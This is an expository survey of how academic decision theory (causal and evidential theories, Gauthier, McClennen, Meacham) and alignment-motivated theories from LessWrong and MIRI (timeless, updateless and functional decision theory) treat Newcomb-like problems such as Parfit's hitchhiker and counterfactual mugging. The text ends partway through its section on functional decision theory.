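# What Academic Decision Theory and Alignment-Motivated Decision Theory Have Taken from Each Other

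## Newcomb's problem and the two groups that study it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what will follow. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the act with the highest total. Philosophers who accept this rule disagree about which probabilities to use, and their disagreement is clearest in Newcomb-like problems. These are decisions in which the agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause, usually because someone predicted the choice or copied the agent.

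Two groups have worked on such problems. The first is professional philosophers, who have argued about them since 1969, mostly in journals, and want to know what it is rational to choose. Their work is academic decision theory. The second group formed in the 2000s to study how an artificial agent should decide. Many of its members have ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, or to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The group's work is alignment-motivated decision theory, named after AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to.

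### Two boxes

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, thought up the original case in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published an essay on it in 1969.

In the usual version today, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He has since gone away, and she knows all of this. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and asked readers only to imagine enormous confidence in it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set it at 99%, which makes the arithmetic easy.

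| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it. If the agent takes one box, that is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If she takes both, the probability is 0.01. With dollars standing in for utility:

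- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum when they work through EDT. It is a slip; they have the right figure when they do the same sum for their own theory.)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Nothing the agent does now can put money into the box or take it out. The probability that the box is full therefore has to be the same number, p, in both calculations:

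- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever p is. The causal decision theorist accepts that the predictor is skilled, so she expects the opaque box to be empty. She takes both boxes anyway because leaving the $1,000 behind would not put money in the opaque box.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for taking both boxes that uses no formula. The agent imagines a friend who has looked inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for her. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so it is hard to see why she should wait for the signal before taking both boxes, or why it matters whether the friend exists.

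The two theories conflict even when the predictor is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. David Lewis, a Princeton philosopher and committed two-boxer, calculated that they disagree once the predictor's average reliability, in the agent's own estimate, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the small prize divided by the large one. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) concluded that quite ordinary situations can qualify as Newcomb problems.

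### The formulas, and how philosophers split

Both theories compute a weighted average over the possible states of the world, s. Write V(a, s) for the value of doing act a in state s. In the compact notation of Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, slightly adapted, they are:

- EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)
- CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ s) × V(a, s)

The first weight, P(s | a), is the conditional probability of s given that the agent does a. The second is the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do a, s would be the case". The two weights agree when the act causes everything it is correlated with, but they differ in Newcomb's problem.

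Richard Jeffrey set out the first formula in a 1965 book. Nozick's essay showed that it can conflict with the principle of dominance, the rule that if one act does better than another in every state, one should do it. Robert Stalnaker suggested the second formula in a 1972 letter to Lewis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. With Stalnaker's weights, maximizing expected utility leads to the same act as following dominance. Gibbard and Harper (1976) developed the suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a discussion paper that they published in a book two years later. They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in bringing things about, and held that only usefulness should guide choice.

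Lewis gave his own version in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He dropped the counterfactuals and averaged over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does:

- Lewis's CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(K) × V(K & a)

Only two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem: that the opaque box is full whatever I do, and that it is empty whatever I do. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each. Brian Skyrms and Howard Sobel also had versions of the theory, and Armendt, who supplied foundations for it, judged all four versions very similar in spirit.

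By the early 1980s there were two worked-out theories with opposite answers to Newcomb's problem. CDT became the more common view among specialists, but EDT always had defenders. Horwich defended it in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, while granting that intuitions about familiar decisions could not settle the matter. One-boxing was popular outside the profession. Slate reports that when Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1973, readers who wrote in favored one box by 5 to 2. Nozick himself was at first a lukewarm two-boxer, but he came to think that the arguments for both choices deserved some weight.

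The one-boxers' best-known argument is a taunt: "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied that a skilled predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, but that this is no reason to be irrational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis asked whether a one-boxer must accept even the first part of this reply, that such a predictor could make irrational people rich. That claim seems like one everyone could accept, whatever irrationality turns out to be.

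Lewis found that one-boxers need not accept the two-boxers' moral that a predictor can reward irrationality. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to make the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. An agent who believes him will treat making that choice as excellent evidence that a million is waiting, which makes the choice rational by EDT's standard. The same choice would have to be both rational and irrational, so the story contradicts itself. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny the moral while two-boxers go on asserting it. Lewis regretfully called this a standoff, since the money proves nothing to anyone not already convinced.

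Causal decision theorists concede that if a person expects a Newcomb problem and the predictor has not yet examined her, CDT favors making herself into a one-boxer, because doing so causes the box to be full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting position as holding that it is rational to cultivate the disposition to one-box but still irrational to one-box when the time comes.

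### Four more cases

The smoking lesion is the standard problem case for EDT. In this case, smoking is pleasant and harmless, and it is correlated with cancer only because a lesion (in some versions a gene) causes both the disease and a taste for smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to Skyrms (1980). An older name, "Fisher's smoking gene problem", appears in the dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983). Schwarz's textbook traces the idea to tobacco companies, which promoted the common-cause story in the 1950s so that people would keep buying cigarettes.

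Schwarz assigns a value of 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to abstaining without cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to abstaining with cancer. Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that one smokes and 0.2 given that one does not. EDT then assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, so an agent who follows it abstains and gives up a pleasure that does her no harm. Under CDT the probability of cancer is the same either way, so smoking is better by 1 and the agent smokes. Defenders of EDT reply with Ellery Eells's "tickle defense", which says, roughly, that an agent who already notices her own craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out a drawback of this defense, which is that it also makes EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem.

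In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. CDT's followers defect, since neither twin can influence the other and defecting always adds $1,000. EDT's followers cooperate, since cooperating is nearly conclusive evidence that the twin will too. Nozick's essay already contained a pair of twins. Lewis went further and argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems side by side, with each prisoner serving as the process that predicts the other. He was answering people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as fantasy, and he pointed out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

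Parfit's hitchhiker is named after Derek Parfit, and its usual source is his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying gains her nothing. An agent who follows CDT therefore refuses to pay. So does one who follows EDT, because she already knows that she is alive and paying would be no further evidence of it. Since both know in advance that they would refuse, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert. If the driver errs equally often in both directions, someone who would pay expects to lose about $11,000, and someone who would not expects to lose about $990,000. Parfit's wider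 point, as Adams (1989) summarizes it, was that a disposition never to deny oneself is often worse for the person who has it. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference page from the alignment side, notes that the same problem arises with a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces, for anyone who values a better chance of survival at more than $1,000.

Transparent Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with both boxes made of glass. The predictor puts in the $1,000,000 if and only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind if she sees both boxes full. Followers of CDT take both boxes when they see that both are full. Followers of EDT do too, because once they see the million, their choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as the hitchhiker's, with the ride as the million and the fare as the $1,000, and that many people would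 pay the driver yet take both boxes only because the two problems are framed differently. That explanation seems too quick, because people may feel bound to pay a driver who saved their life and whom they promised to pay, without having any view about predictors.

| Case | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate |
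| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes |

In the last two rows, the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection applies to evidential decision theorists as well as causal ones. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay the driver *because* payers do better has to look for a third theory.

### The second group

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a founder of the institute that became MIRI, posted *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on 31 January 2008. In his version, the predictor is a superintelligence named Omega that has been right on all 100 occasions observed so far. The post's slogan is that rational agents should win, and much of it restates, more forcefully, the old taunt that asks two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so rational. Yudkowsky also argued that Omega treats people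 fairly. A being that paid people for having a certain gene, or for reasoning in a certain way, would be playing favorites, but Omega pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason, and agents are free to choose either way. On this view, people shouldn't call themselves more rational than someone whose choice is the only thing they envy.

Yudkowsky quoted the causal decision theorist's answer at length from James Joyce's 1999 book on CDT. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, readily admits that she wishes she were the one-boxing type, but says she is wishing for the other woman's options, not endorsing her choice. The two sides disagree about whether the full box should be attributed to the one-boxer's options or to her choice, so the post does not resolve Lewis's standoff. Yudkowsky said that he had not refuted CDT. He wrote that he had a theory, but that it would take a small book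 to set out, and he would finish it only if somebody accepted it as a PhD thesis.

The kind of agent under discussion did change. Yudkowsky's stated field was self-modifying AI, and the philosophers' concession about dispositions is immediately useful when the agent is a program. An AI that follows CDT, can rewrite its own code and foresees a Newcomb problem will rewrite itself to take one box. Its designer would then want to know what the AI will turn itself into, and whether there is any reason not to build that in the first place.

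Other features of software make the remaining cases realistic. Two copies of one program are exact twins, and someone who can read a program, or run it on a test input, could predict its behavior very well. Lewis anticipated part of this in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict a person is to put a replica in the same predicament, and that the replica might be "a pattern of bits in a computer". He used the idea to remove inessential details from the puzzle, and he still favored defecting against his replica.

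The LessWrong discussions of 2009 started from the point of view of a program making a decision. That August, Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, opened *Towards a New Decision Theory* by asking readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to their own source code and a string of memories and sensory data as input. If the algorithm returns a different output, then every program that calls it on that input receives the different output too, including a predictor's simulation. Dai's proposal grew into updateless decision theory (UDT). People were already using the name of Yudkowsky's theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), but he had not yet published an account of it, and one commenter under Dai's post asked what they thought they were talking about. Within days Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. MIRI later supported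 the work that led to functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in their 2017 paper. Kocurek, who favors CDT, likewise traces FDT's original motivation to artificial agents that may have access to their own source code.

This group took nearly all of its starting material from academic philosophy. Nozick, Skyrms, Lewis and Parfit supplied the cases, and Gibbard, Harper and Joyce developed the theory it reacted against. Of the five cases above, Yudkowsky and Soares credit only transparent Newcomb to someone outside academic philosophy, the computer scientist Gary Drescher, who described it in a 2006 book. Yudkowsky's 2008 post refers readers to an anthology and a doctoral thesis for the literature, but it attributes Nozick's founding essay to Newcomb and never mentions Nozick.

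The two groups have exchanged many ideas since then. For each exchange, we can ask what one side borrowed from the other, with or without acknowledgment, which published objections or earlier versions of the idea it missed, and what the other side then used in its own work.

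## Updateless decision theory and the philosophers who came close to it first

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, and Dai updateless decision theory, to do better than CDT and EDT on cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb. Several philosophers had already come close to these theories. The earliest, David Gauthier, had argued since the 1970s that a rational person keeps agreements even when she would gain by breaking them, and other philosophers had spent decades explaining why they disagreed.

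### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky (2010) argues in *Timeless Decision Theory* that ordinary causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, leave something out. Suppose that two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both but have not done the sum yourself, and a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You give each screen a 50% chance of showing the first number. Because you know that the screens will agree, you also give a 50% chance, not 25%, to both showing it. Yet according to an ordinary causal diagram, once you know the full physical state of both machines, seeing one screen should not change your estimate of what the other will show.

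Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the unknown result of the calculation, with an arrow to each screen. He denies that this makes numbers physical causes. The node represents the agent's ignorance of what her own beliefs imply, and that ignorance happens to behave as a common cause would.

In the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a second calculator running the agent's own computation. TDT then works as follows:

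1. Draw the causal diagram of the problem, with a node for the output of the computation that the agent is now running.
2. Draw arrows from that node to everything that depends on the same computation, such as the agent's act, the predictor's simulation of her or a twin's choice.
3. For each possible output, work out the expected utility of the world on the supposition that the node has that value.
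4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

If the output is "one box", the simulation also gives "one box" and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it is "both boxes", she gets $1,000. A causal decision theorist compares her options by imagining that her act varies while the simulation stays fixed. Yudkowsky regards this as imagining one computation with two different results.

Yudkowsky replaces the smoking lesion problem with one about chewing gum, because smoking does cause cancer. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, which protects them a little. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. The gene affects which computation a person runs but not what that computation outputs, so supposing a different output doesn't change the probability of having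 the gene. The TDT agent therefore chews gum, and it still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky put off stating the algorithm formally because he wanted to add further steps, and the paper ends without a formal statement.

He writes that TDT formalizes "superrationality", an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In a 1983 *Scientific American* column, Hofstadter argued that perfect reasoners in identical positions know they will all make the same choice, so each should make the choice that is best if everyone makes it. He tested this on twenty friends by mail. Each played a prisoner's dilemma against all the others at once. In each pairing, both players earned $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected, while a player who defected alone earned $5. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all twenty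 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

LessWrong writers also knew Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) well. Drescher held that a choice can be a means to something it does not cause, and used this to defend cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even when the boxes are transparent. Yudkowsky's paper lists the book in a footnote, among other decision theories already in the literature.

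### Paying up after losing the toss

Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong in March 2009. In it, Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You had never heard of the arrangement before, and you will never meet Omega again.

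Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $100. Nesov added that the coin is deterministic, so a reader who believes in many quantum worlds cannot assume that a counterpart in another world saw heads and received the $10,000.

The prediction need not be perfect. If Omega is right with probability q, whether you would pay or refuse, paying is the better policy when 5,000 × (2q − 1) is more than 50, or when q exceeds 0.505. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold for an ordinary Newcomb problem with prizes of $100 and $10,000. Judged before you see the coin, then, the mugging requires about as accurate a predictor as Newcomb's problem, and all the extra difficulty comes from having seen how the coin landed.

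Nesov may not have been the first to think of the problem. According to a comment under the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 that Joshua Von Korff had devised the same one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* also credits Von Korff with a procedure that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

Agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay Omega. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. TDT agents also refuse. A TDT agent first updates on what she has observed, and her computation doesn't influence the coin. After hearing "tails", she compares possible outputs only in worlds where the coin landed tails, and in those worlds refusing leaves her $100 better off.

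The hitchhiker is different because the agent's arrival in the city does depend on her computation, through the driver's prediction. When she imagines refusing to pay, she must also imagine never having got the lift. Yudkowsky said in July 2009 that TDT covered the hitchhiker but that he had no general theory that paid Omega, though he thought paying was the only answer an agent could endorse on reflection. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer undefined. Abram Demski of MIRI lists the mugging as a problem that TDT gets wrong and UDT gets right in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation with two philosophers from the funder Open Philanthropy.

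### Dai's algorithm

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed in August 2009. The agent is a program S that turns an input X into an output Y. It decides like this:

1. Start with a list of programs that might describe the world, and a utility function over the ways they might run.
2. For each possible Y, estimate how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Dai left this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called its design an open problem.
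3. Return the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(E) × U(E), where E stands for a complete history of how the programs run.

None of these steps requires the agent to discard worlds that its observations have ruled out. Dai wrote the mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100 and the coin's two results have equal weight. An agent that returns "give $100" ends with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is Nesov's $4,950, so the agent gives Omega the money.

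The agent still responds to evidence. In Dai's second example, it draws balls from an urn holding five red and five white, and earns points for accurate probabilities. After any history of draws, the best forecast is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so the agent first forecasts 0.5 and, after drawing one red ball, 4/9. It behaves like someone who updates, because a good policy prescribes different forecasts for different histories.

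The original algorithm had a flaw, which Dai fixed in February 2010. Suppose that Omega copies you, labels the copies 1 and 2, and pays both of them $10 if one picks A and the other picks B. Copy 1 gets no help from asking which output is best on input 1, since that depends on what the program returns on input 2. The repair is to choose the whole table of inputs and outputs at once. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent finds the mapping f with the highest value of

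- EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f. On receiving X, it returns f(X). This is the version people usually mean when they say that UDT chooses policies.

The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends heavily on its prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would not have paid Omega. With Nesov's stakes, paying is the better policy only if the prior chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is below about one in three. One reply was that someone already facing Omega need not worry about No-mega, but an updateless agent cannot dismiss No-mega on those grounds. More than a decade later, Demski still considered it a basic problem that nobody could say which prior UDT should use or how much an agent should know before freezing its prior.

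### Gauthier's disposition and McClennen's plan

Gauthier wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational. His *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for her given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, even when cheating would benefit her more, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing.

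Let cheating a cooperator be worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being cheated 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a cheat fools one of them. The expected payoffs are:

- Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximizer does better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognize each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them.

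Few philosophers objected to that part. They objected to Gauthier's next step, that if it is rational to have a disposition, then it is rational to act on it. In 1984 he had applied this to nuclear deterrence. He argued that if a threat to retaliate prevents enough attacks to be worth the risk, then carrying it out is rational even after deterrence has failed. This closely resembles paying the counterfactual mugger. In both cases, the agent accepts a pure loss in the situation that actually arose, because the policy does well on average.

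Parfit answered Gauthier in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined two people on a desert island, one of whom has a bomb and is firmly disposed to carry out his threats. The other would benefit from becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, because threatening him would then be pointless. If the first man mistakenly threatens him anyway, Gauthier's principle implies that it is rational to ignore the threat, even knowing that it will be carried out and kill them both. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but that the resulting acts are still irrational.

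Gauthier later narrowed his position. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves one better off than never having adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test, because surviving and paying $1,000 is better than dying. The retaliator fails it, and so, it seems, does anyone who pays Omega after tails. Gauthier was the philosopher best known for this kind of reasoning, and he had abandoned it in the cases most like Nesov's fifteen years before Nesov's post.

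Edward McClennen made plans do the work that dispositions do for Gauthier. He distinguished a sophisticated chooser, who foresees that she will later want to abandon her plan and settles for one she will stick to, from a resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan overall and carries it out. Yudkowsky takes a game from McClennen's 1985 chapter on the subject. Row moves first, and the payoffs are for Row and then Column:

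| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column always does better by playing U. Row expects this and plays D, so each gets 2, when Row could have had 4 and Column 3. Column might buy a device that prevents her from playing U, which would leave her with perhaps 2.8. As in the hitchhiker's problem, where the driver is in Row's position, a resolute Column gets the full 3 if Row recognizes that she is resolute.

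McClennen developed the view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). It has faced two lasting objections. One is that it is hard to explain what the resolute chooser is doing when she sticks to her plan. If she still prefers to deviate when the time comes, she acts against her own preference. If making the plan changed her preference, she is an ordinary maximizer with new preferences.

Michael Bratman pressed the other objection in the 1990s, using Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The payment depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon it is already settled whether you get the money. Bratman argued that an agent always acts at a particular time, when only some things are still up to her, and that resolute choice ignores this.

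Yudkowsky discusses McClennen at some length, but not these critics. His main response is that it would be better still to use an algorithm that always gives the same answer, so that one needs no resoluteness. A causal decision theorist can reply that her preferences never reverse, since only an early decision causes the box to be full. Yudkowsky answers that one-boxers get the same payoff no matter when they decide, so the timing should not matter.

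Yudkowsky applies the same standard to EDT with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. A subject drinks one of two sodas without knowing which. One brings $1 million and an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream; the other brings no money and a craving for vanilla. Eating vanilla pays $1,000. An evidential agent would commit herself to vanilla beforehand but picks chocolate when the time comes to choose. Yudkowsky admits that his argument from timing "only thinly conceals the root of the disagreement", since a causal theorist cares precisely about who causes the money to be there.

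The paper contains something like an answer to Bratman. In its last chapter, Yudkowsky argues that nobody *changes* the future any more than they change the past. He thinks a decision determines an outcome, and can do so even when the outcome is already fixed. Someone persuaded by this will find the agent's place in time less important. The argument doesn't help with the mugging, though, where an agent following Yudkowsky's own theory updates on the coin and refuses to pay. An agent following Dai's theory does pay, but Dai's post presented sticking to the prior as a feature of the design, and he offered no defense of it.

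Gauthier does not appear in Yudkowsky's references, though his chapter comes immediately before McClennen's in the anthology that Yudkowsky cites and had recommended in 2009 to anyone starting on these problems. LessWrong readers did hear about the dispute in August 2010, when the philosopher Richard Chappell posted *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which identified the forum's outlook with Gauthier's and set out Parfit's case against it.

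### Fisher, Meacham and Spohn

Justin Fisher's undated manuscript *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* tries to repair Gauthier's version. Fisher's theory evaluates dispositions from a "critical point" before the act. He grants that intuitions about cases favor neither his theory nor CDT, but argues that his better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality.

One LessWrong commenter who knew Fisher's manuscript asked more than once what TDT added to it. Another replied that Fisher's critical point comes too late if the predictor took its snapshot of the world before the agent was born. The first commenter suggested moving the critical point to the beginning of time, which would bring Fisher's theory very close to Dai's.

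The closest match is in Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Meacham was responding to a 2004 paper in which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents led to disaster by a series of individually sensible choices. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. Each slice is worth eating whatever she does about the others, but if she eats infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden. She could avoid expulsion if she could bind herself in advance to stop at some point. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that a decision rule is not at fault when it ruins only agents who cannot bind themselves.

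Meacham thought this claim should be rejected. It could be defended by arguing that *every* rule ruins such agents. In reply, he described cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do at the start, even if she never had the chance to bind herself. The theory has a causal and an evidential version. Meacham discussed its independent interest only in footnote 34, which covers what LessWrong writers would call updatelessness.

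The journal received the paper in 2008, and Meacham's 2009 draft is dated 20 May, three months before Dai's post. There is no sign that either man knew of the other's work. Years later Dai agreed that cohesive decision theory seems equivalent to an updateless form of CDT or EDT. He thought he had come across the paper before and forgotten it.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion" (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He kept the causal decision rule but expanded the causal model to include the causes of the agent's act, namely her beliefs, desires and intentions. Those same states cause the prediction, so if she decides at that level, one-boxing has good effects. By the same reasoning, she should drink Kavka's toxin. In a 2007 paper, Spohn had also offered a rationale for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

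In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the theory's rule or from a closely similar case.

| | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, 1986 | One box* | Pay* | Cooperate* | Pay* |
| Gauthier, 1994 | One box* | Pay* | Cooperate* | Refuse* |
| McClennen | One box, if she had planned to* | Pay* | Cooperate* | No verdict without an earlier plan* |
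| Fisher | One box* | Pay* | Unclear | Depends on the critical point* |
| Meacham | One box* | Pay* | Cooperate (evidential version)*; defect (causal version)* | Pay* |
| Spohn | Unclear | Pay* | Cooperate* | Refuse* |
| TDT | One box* | Pay | Cooperate | Refuse |
| UDT | One box* | Pay* | Cooperate* | Pay |

The theories barely differ over Parfit's hitchhiker, but they do differ over the counterfactual mugging. McClennen has you carry out a plan you made earlier. Nesov stipulated that you learn of the game only after the coin toss, so you have no plan to carry out. Dai and Meacham avoid this gap by asking what plan you *would* have made.

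### What the programmers added

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, in the same conversation as Demski, sorts decision theories by three independent questions: whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm, whether she evaluates her options causally or evidentially, and whether she updates. Philosophers had worked on the second question since the 1970s, and Meacham had an updateless answer to the third. The LessWrong writers' best claim to originality is on the first question.

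Gauthier's cooperators must be able to read each other's characters, and McClennen's Row must know that Column is resolute. By contrast, TDT and UDT agents cooperate with a copy they cannot observe or communicate with, because the same computation determines what both do. Hofstadter had this idea in 1983 but no decision rule to go with it.

Treating the agent as a program also greatly weakens the first objection to resolute choice, because a program needs no willpower to return the output its designer specified. Parfit's objection still fully applies to the separate question of whether a person has reason to behave like that program.

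The most distinctive addition is a new problem more than a new solution. In September 2009 Nesov discussed a version of the mugging in which Omega consults a distant digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. Before doing the calculation, an agent might give even odds to the digit being odd or even. But standard probability theory assigns every mathematical truth probability 1, so an agent with standard initial beliefs would never have committed to paying for the sake of a reward that depends on pi having a different digit. Dai's theory at least has a place for this uncertainty, in a subroutine he left unspecified.

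*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a MIRI paper by Soares and Fallenstein (2015), presents "policy selection and logical counterfactuals" as two recent insights. Logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a computation had a different output, were fairly new to decision theory, but policy selection was not. Game theorists had compared whole strategies since the 1940s, and McClennen and Meacham had both asked whether an agent should stick to the best one. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz later complained about missing citations of this kind.

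The philosopher Preston Greene gave the family a name in "Success-First Decision Theories" (2018). A success-first theorist begins with the observation that some agents end up better off than others, and looks for the theory whose followers do best across the range of problems they might face. Most decision theorists instead begin with an account of expected utility and then defend whatever it recommends. Greene thought EDT fails the success-first test because its success in Newcomb's problem does not carry over to other cases. He defended the approach as an experimental one, in which theories are judged by their results.

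The label suits Fisher and the alignment writers well, and Spohn less well, since he claimed only to be applying CDT properly. It also makes plain that supporters of this family of theories have to defend their choice of which problems count. Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon gives a million to anyone he believes is disposed to take *two* boxes. Supporters of the newer theories may call that unfair, but Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than the original problem, where the demon does the same for people disposed to take one.

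## Functional decision theory and the referee report against it

Yudkowsky had never stated TDT formally, and Dai had set out UDT in forum posts. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to put this work into a form philosophers could assess, and submitted the result to a philosophy journal. Their functional decision theory (FDT) is closer to Dai's theory than to Yudkowsky's. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he thought the name originally stood for "UDT-ish approaches to decision theory", which leaves out TDT.

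An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function of her beliefs, goals and observations. She chooses the act that would have the best results if the function returned it.

### Changing the output instead of the act

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems that compute the same function both "subjunctively depend" on it. In Yudkowsky's example of two distant calculators, both would show something different if the function had a different output. What someone in Paris writes down after reading a calculator also depends on the function, through ordinary causation, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

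A predictor who works out what an agent will do, in his head or on a computer, is in effect computing her decision function, so his prediction subjunctively depends on that function. A lesion that causes both smoking and cancer does not compute her decision function.

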